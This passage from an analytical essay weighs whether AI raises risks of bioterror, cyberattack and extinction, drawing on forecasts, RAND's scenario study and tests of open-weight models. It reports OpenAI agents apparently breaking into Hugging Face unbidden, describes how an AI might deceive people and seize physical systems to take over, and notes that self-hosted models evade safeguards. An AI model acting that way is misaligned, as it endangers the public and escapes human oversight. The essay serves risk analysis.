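The number of able people rises elevenfold but the risk rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly able people are less likely to try. Righetti estimates that about 0.3 in a million able biologists with a PhD would attempt such an attack in a given year. For science and engineering graduates, the estimate is 0.03 in a million, rising to 0.06 with AI. In the model, AI therefore increases willingness as well as ability, presumably because more people would attempt an easier project.

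In this scenario, AI doesn't affect how likely an attack is to become an epidemic (about 20%) or how many people would then die (about 2.5 million). Righetti estimates that expected deaths would rise to 50,000 a year if AI also helped people discover new viruses.

These numbers are very uncertain. The 90% range for the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI is 0.15% to 13%, and its low end equals the central estimate without AI. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave similar central estimates, 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it. But they had seen Righetti's report, so their agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would have been.

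The 10% is also a supposition. In Active Site's laboratory trial, 2025 models gave novices no measurable help in completing the core tasks.

### What forecasters made of a test result

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters to estimate the chance that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%. That median rose to 1.5% when the experts supposed that AI had matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. If those rates lasted ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher one.

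Most participants didn't expect AI to match the best team until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk was already five times what they thought.

The fivefold rise probably reflects more than the risk added by troubleshooting ability. The question supposed that AI would have this ability by early 2026. Anyone who had expected it in the 2030s might have concluded that AI in general was progressing much faster than they had thought, and raised their estimate for that reason too.

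The experts also gave a median estimate of 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. This is slightly lower than their estimate for success on the written test, even though making a virus is much closer to causing an epidemic, so small differences between these medians evidently mean little.

The experts expected safeguards to reduce the risk much more. Their median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if governments required the most capable models to stay closed, companies protected those models against misuse, and the law made suppliers of synthetic DNA screen customers and orders. By their estimates, these measures would remove about nine tenths of the risk that AI had added.

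The Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to 77 superforecasters and experts around the time of Active Site's trial. Their median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, although o3 had already matched the best virologists on the written test. We can't compare the two surveys exactly, because the second had different respondents and its question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, o3's success doesn't seem to have changed people's estimates nearly as much as the first survey implied it would.

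After learning that AI hadn't helped novices finish the core tasks, 26 of the 65 people who replied lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2%. Respondents also gave estimates for hypothetical future trials. The median was 0.7% if 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and 1.3% if half succeeded with AI. A tenfold rise in laboratory success raised the forecast risk only about fourfold, which fits the formula because laboratory skill affects just part of it.

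These forecasters expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Past forecasts on such questions have been wrong in both directions. People overestimated how much AI would help with lab work in 2025, but they also expected AI to take years longer than it did to match the virologists on a written test.

### Severe harm and extinction

An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would be a catastrophe, but more than 99.99% of humanity would survive. In May 2025, a RAND Corporation team published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examined whether AI could kill everyone, but not whether it would want to. The lead author, Michael Vermeer, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an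 extinction threat, and tried to disprove it.

The table combines Vermeer's account with passages from the report that appear in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

| Scenario | What AI would have to do | Physical limits | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Deceive the people who control the weapons, or gain control itself | The world's 12,000 or so warheads could not hit everyone or contaminate all farmland | No plausible route to extinction |
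| Engineered pathogens | Start a pandemic, then reach isolated survivors | A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave over 800,000 alive | Possible, but the team couldn't judge how likely |
| Geoengineering | Arrange secret production of very powerful greenhouse gases on an industrial scale | Few, since industry could make enough to render the Earth uninhabitable | A true extinction threat, though AI's role is unclear |

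Extinction is a very demanding standard. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually restore the species. To leave only 4,000 people alive out of eight billion, a disease would have to kill all but one person in two million. A disease that spared one person in 10,000 would leave 800,000 survivors.

RAND concluded that to cause extinction, an AI would need to have extinction as an objective, control the relevant physical systems, persuade or deceive people into helping it and hiding what it did, and keep running without people to maintain it. Of these four requirements, persuasion depends most directly on ability. In some experiments, AI has already been more persuasive than trained people, but the effects mostly faded within months, and a secret industrial project might need people's help for years.

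The objective depends on willingness, and physical control depends largely on access, which can grow even if AI gets no more intelligent. In a paper on robotics, RAND warns that a software update could one day be enough to make millions of robots serve a hostile AI. Such robots might also help an AI keep running without people. At present, an AI that killed most of humanity would probably soon lose its electricity and data centres.

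RAND's conclusions rest partly on facts that greater intelligence can't change, such as how many warheads already exist. But they also rest on the team's failure to find a way around certain obstacles. This is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician might miss a plan that a much better planner would find. RAND also acknowledges that the scenarios could occur together, and a less lethal disease might be enough if another disaster struck the survivors.

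Existential Risk Observatory's reply to the study, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, argues that the decisive event would be a loss of human control. An AI that had taken control could kill people by almost any method and would have no reason to hurry. This is a good objection to any argument that relies on an AI having to finish its work before society collapses. But someone still has to explain how the AI would take control and keep it, which would require many of the same kinds of access.

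In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but can never regain influence over their future. They argue that each step towards such an outcome needs its own evidence. Showing that an AI can shut down a power grid, for example, doesn't show that people couldn't restart it.

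Causing severe harm requires much less than causing extinction. A human attacker can supply the objective, and the AI doesn't have to outlast civilisation or find isolated survivors. If an AI gets better at breaking into networks, criminals can use the improvement immediately, while society still has working electricity. The same improvement would help with only part of one of RAND's four requirements for extinction.

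### Who wants to use it, and who can

Most people who could do great harm never try, so the number of attempts depends mainly on a small minority. Better AI could enlarge that minority by making crime easier or safer for the criminal. It could also draw in people already committing other crimes. If burglars give up burglary to break into networks instead, network crime will rise more than total crime.

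An AI may also attack even if no one wants to cause harm, as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face apparently did. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that AI can be dangerous without being malevolent. A forecast based only on human terrorists and criminals omits such cases.

People who want to attack also need access to a capable model, and companies can't refuse requests or ban users once people have downloaded one. The American standards agency NIST (2026) notes in its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, that people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well it resists hostile prompts. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks on hacking or potentially dangerous biology in a test by the non-profit SaferAI.

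In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. The lag had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short hacking exercises, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, a simulated company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older, so the estimate understates DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on long attacks.

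AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance. Its tests covered only hacking, but AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data that put the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months.

Price also affects how many attempts an attacker can make. An attempt on The Last Ones with AISI's maximum budget cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. With $1,000, an attacker could make about 12 attempts with a Claude model or 840 with DeepSeek's. But cheap attempts are useful only if the model has some chance of success.

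AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, later tested another Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones and finished once in ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, about five months older, had averaged 16 steps and never finished. The leading American models at the time of the Kimi K3 test averaged 28.5. The best closed models improved so quickly in the spring of 2026 that the same lag in months can leave a larger gap in ability.

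The gap was also wide on a test of exploiting flaws in a web browser's code. The leading American models gained the most serious kind of control in 20 of 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may have done poorly because its developer trained it on the answers of American models, whose safeguards block advanced hacking requests. If so, safeguards on closed models may also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open ones. But the claim about Kimi K3's training is an accusation by a White House adviser, and the model could have done poorly for other reasons.

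### Does attack or defence gain more?

Defenders can protect themselves in the months before open models catch up. How much this helps depends partly on what they are protecting. Suppose a program has 20 serious flaws, and an AI model has a 90% chance of finding each one in a single search. A company that searches once and repairs what it finds will have two flaws left on average. If the model missed those two by bad luck, a second search will probably find them. If it missed them because it can't recognise that kind of flaw, an attacker with the same model will miss them too.

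A company that uses a model to search its software thoroughly for flaws leaves few for an attacker with the same model to find. The attacker needs a better model, or a flaw that the company found but didn't repair. This favours defenders who get new models early and can install repairs quickly. A software firm may install a repair in days, while a hospital may need a year to replace an old machine that nobody can update.

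Searching for flaws also does not stop attackers who trick employees into giving them access. AI might help defenders spot a suspicious message or login, but it also helps attackers write more convincing messages.

Recent test results mostly favour attackers. The newest models reliably took over AISI's Zero Energy network, but nobody was defending it, so the results provide a good deal of evidence about p and very little about d. Irregular's results are more favourable to defenders, since GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at avoiding detection. If that remains true, alert defenders could stop many attacks by models that are otherwise much more capable.

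In June 2026, leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI models would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). These officials may know more than the public because they see secret reports. But a warning about faster attacks doesn't show whether defence will improve as much.

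Open-weight models also help defenders, because an organisation can run them without sending its data to another company. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to respond to the July attack. A rule that kept all such models from the public would take this option away from defenders who can't get special access to closed models.

Defence is slower in biology than in software. A software company can repair a flaw on millions of computers in a day, but health workers have to vaccinate people one at a time, after others have developed, tested and manufactured the vaccine. AI may speed up the design of a vaccine much more than the rest of the process. An attacker who has already made a pathogen doesn't have to wait for any of this, so defenders seem to be at a disadvantage once an outbreak has begun.

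Before an outbreak, defenders have advantages of their own. An attacker needs physical materials, and suppliers can check who is ordering what. Defenders don't need to be more intelligent than the attacker to do this, although a clever attacker may be better at deceiving a supplier. The experts who expected safeguards to remove most of the added risk assumed both screening and closed models. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a December 2024 review, found that studies of the whole subject were at an early stage and often speculative. Much of the evidence on defence is still expert judgement.

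Vermeer also recommends better pandemic surveillance, which would reduce the damage from natural outbreaks as well as deliberate ones. Such measures are worth having even if AI adds very little risk.

### Observations that would change the estimate

Nobody can yet test a superintelligence, but researchers can look at what happens as existing systems become more capable. These observations would support the view that superintelligence raises the overall risk:

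| Observation | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Abler models complete more whole attacks, even against active defenders | AISI found large gains on whole attacks, but its simulated networks had no active defenders |
| Abler models help more people finish difficult laboratory work | The 2025 trial found no clear gain on the full sequence, and researchers have yet to publish a similar trial with 2026 models |
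| Total damage from attacks rises as AI improves | British reports of AI-assisted attacks rose sharply in November 2026, but they count incidents, not damage |
| Dangerous abilities reach the public before defenders are ready | The lag on hacking tasks shrank to four to seven months, according to AISI, but readiness varies greatly between organisations |
| AI systems start harmful attacks that no person wanted | The attack on Hugging Face seems to be an example |

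Other observations would count against it:

| Observation | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Abler models stop doing better at attacks, although there is room to improve | Irregular found this for avoiding detection, in one comparison of two models |
| Defenders with the same AI keep successful attacks at or below the old level | AISI's tests can't settle this, and real incidents lack a good comparison |
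| Lack of materials or practical skill stops projects, however good the advice | The 2025 trial gives some support, but many novices there had received bad advice |
| Safeguards keep dangerous help from most people who want it | Experts expected a large benefit, but safeguards on open-weight models are weak |
| Very few of the newly able people try to do harm | Righetti assumes this, based on past cases in which attackers had no such AI |

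Cyberattacks are common, so a large change in their number or cost should show up within a few years, even if researchers find it hard to say how much AI contributed. Biological catastrophes are so rare that five years without one would reveal very little about the risk. The chance of five such years is 98.5% if the yearly risk is 0.3%, and still about 93% if the yearly risk is 1.5%. Researchers will learn more from laboratory trials and from tests of whether DNA suppliers catch suspicious orders.
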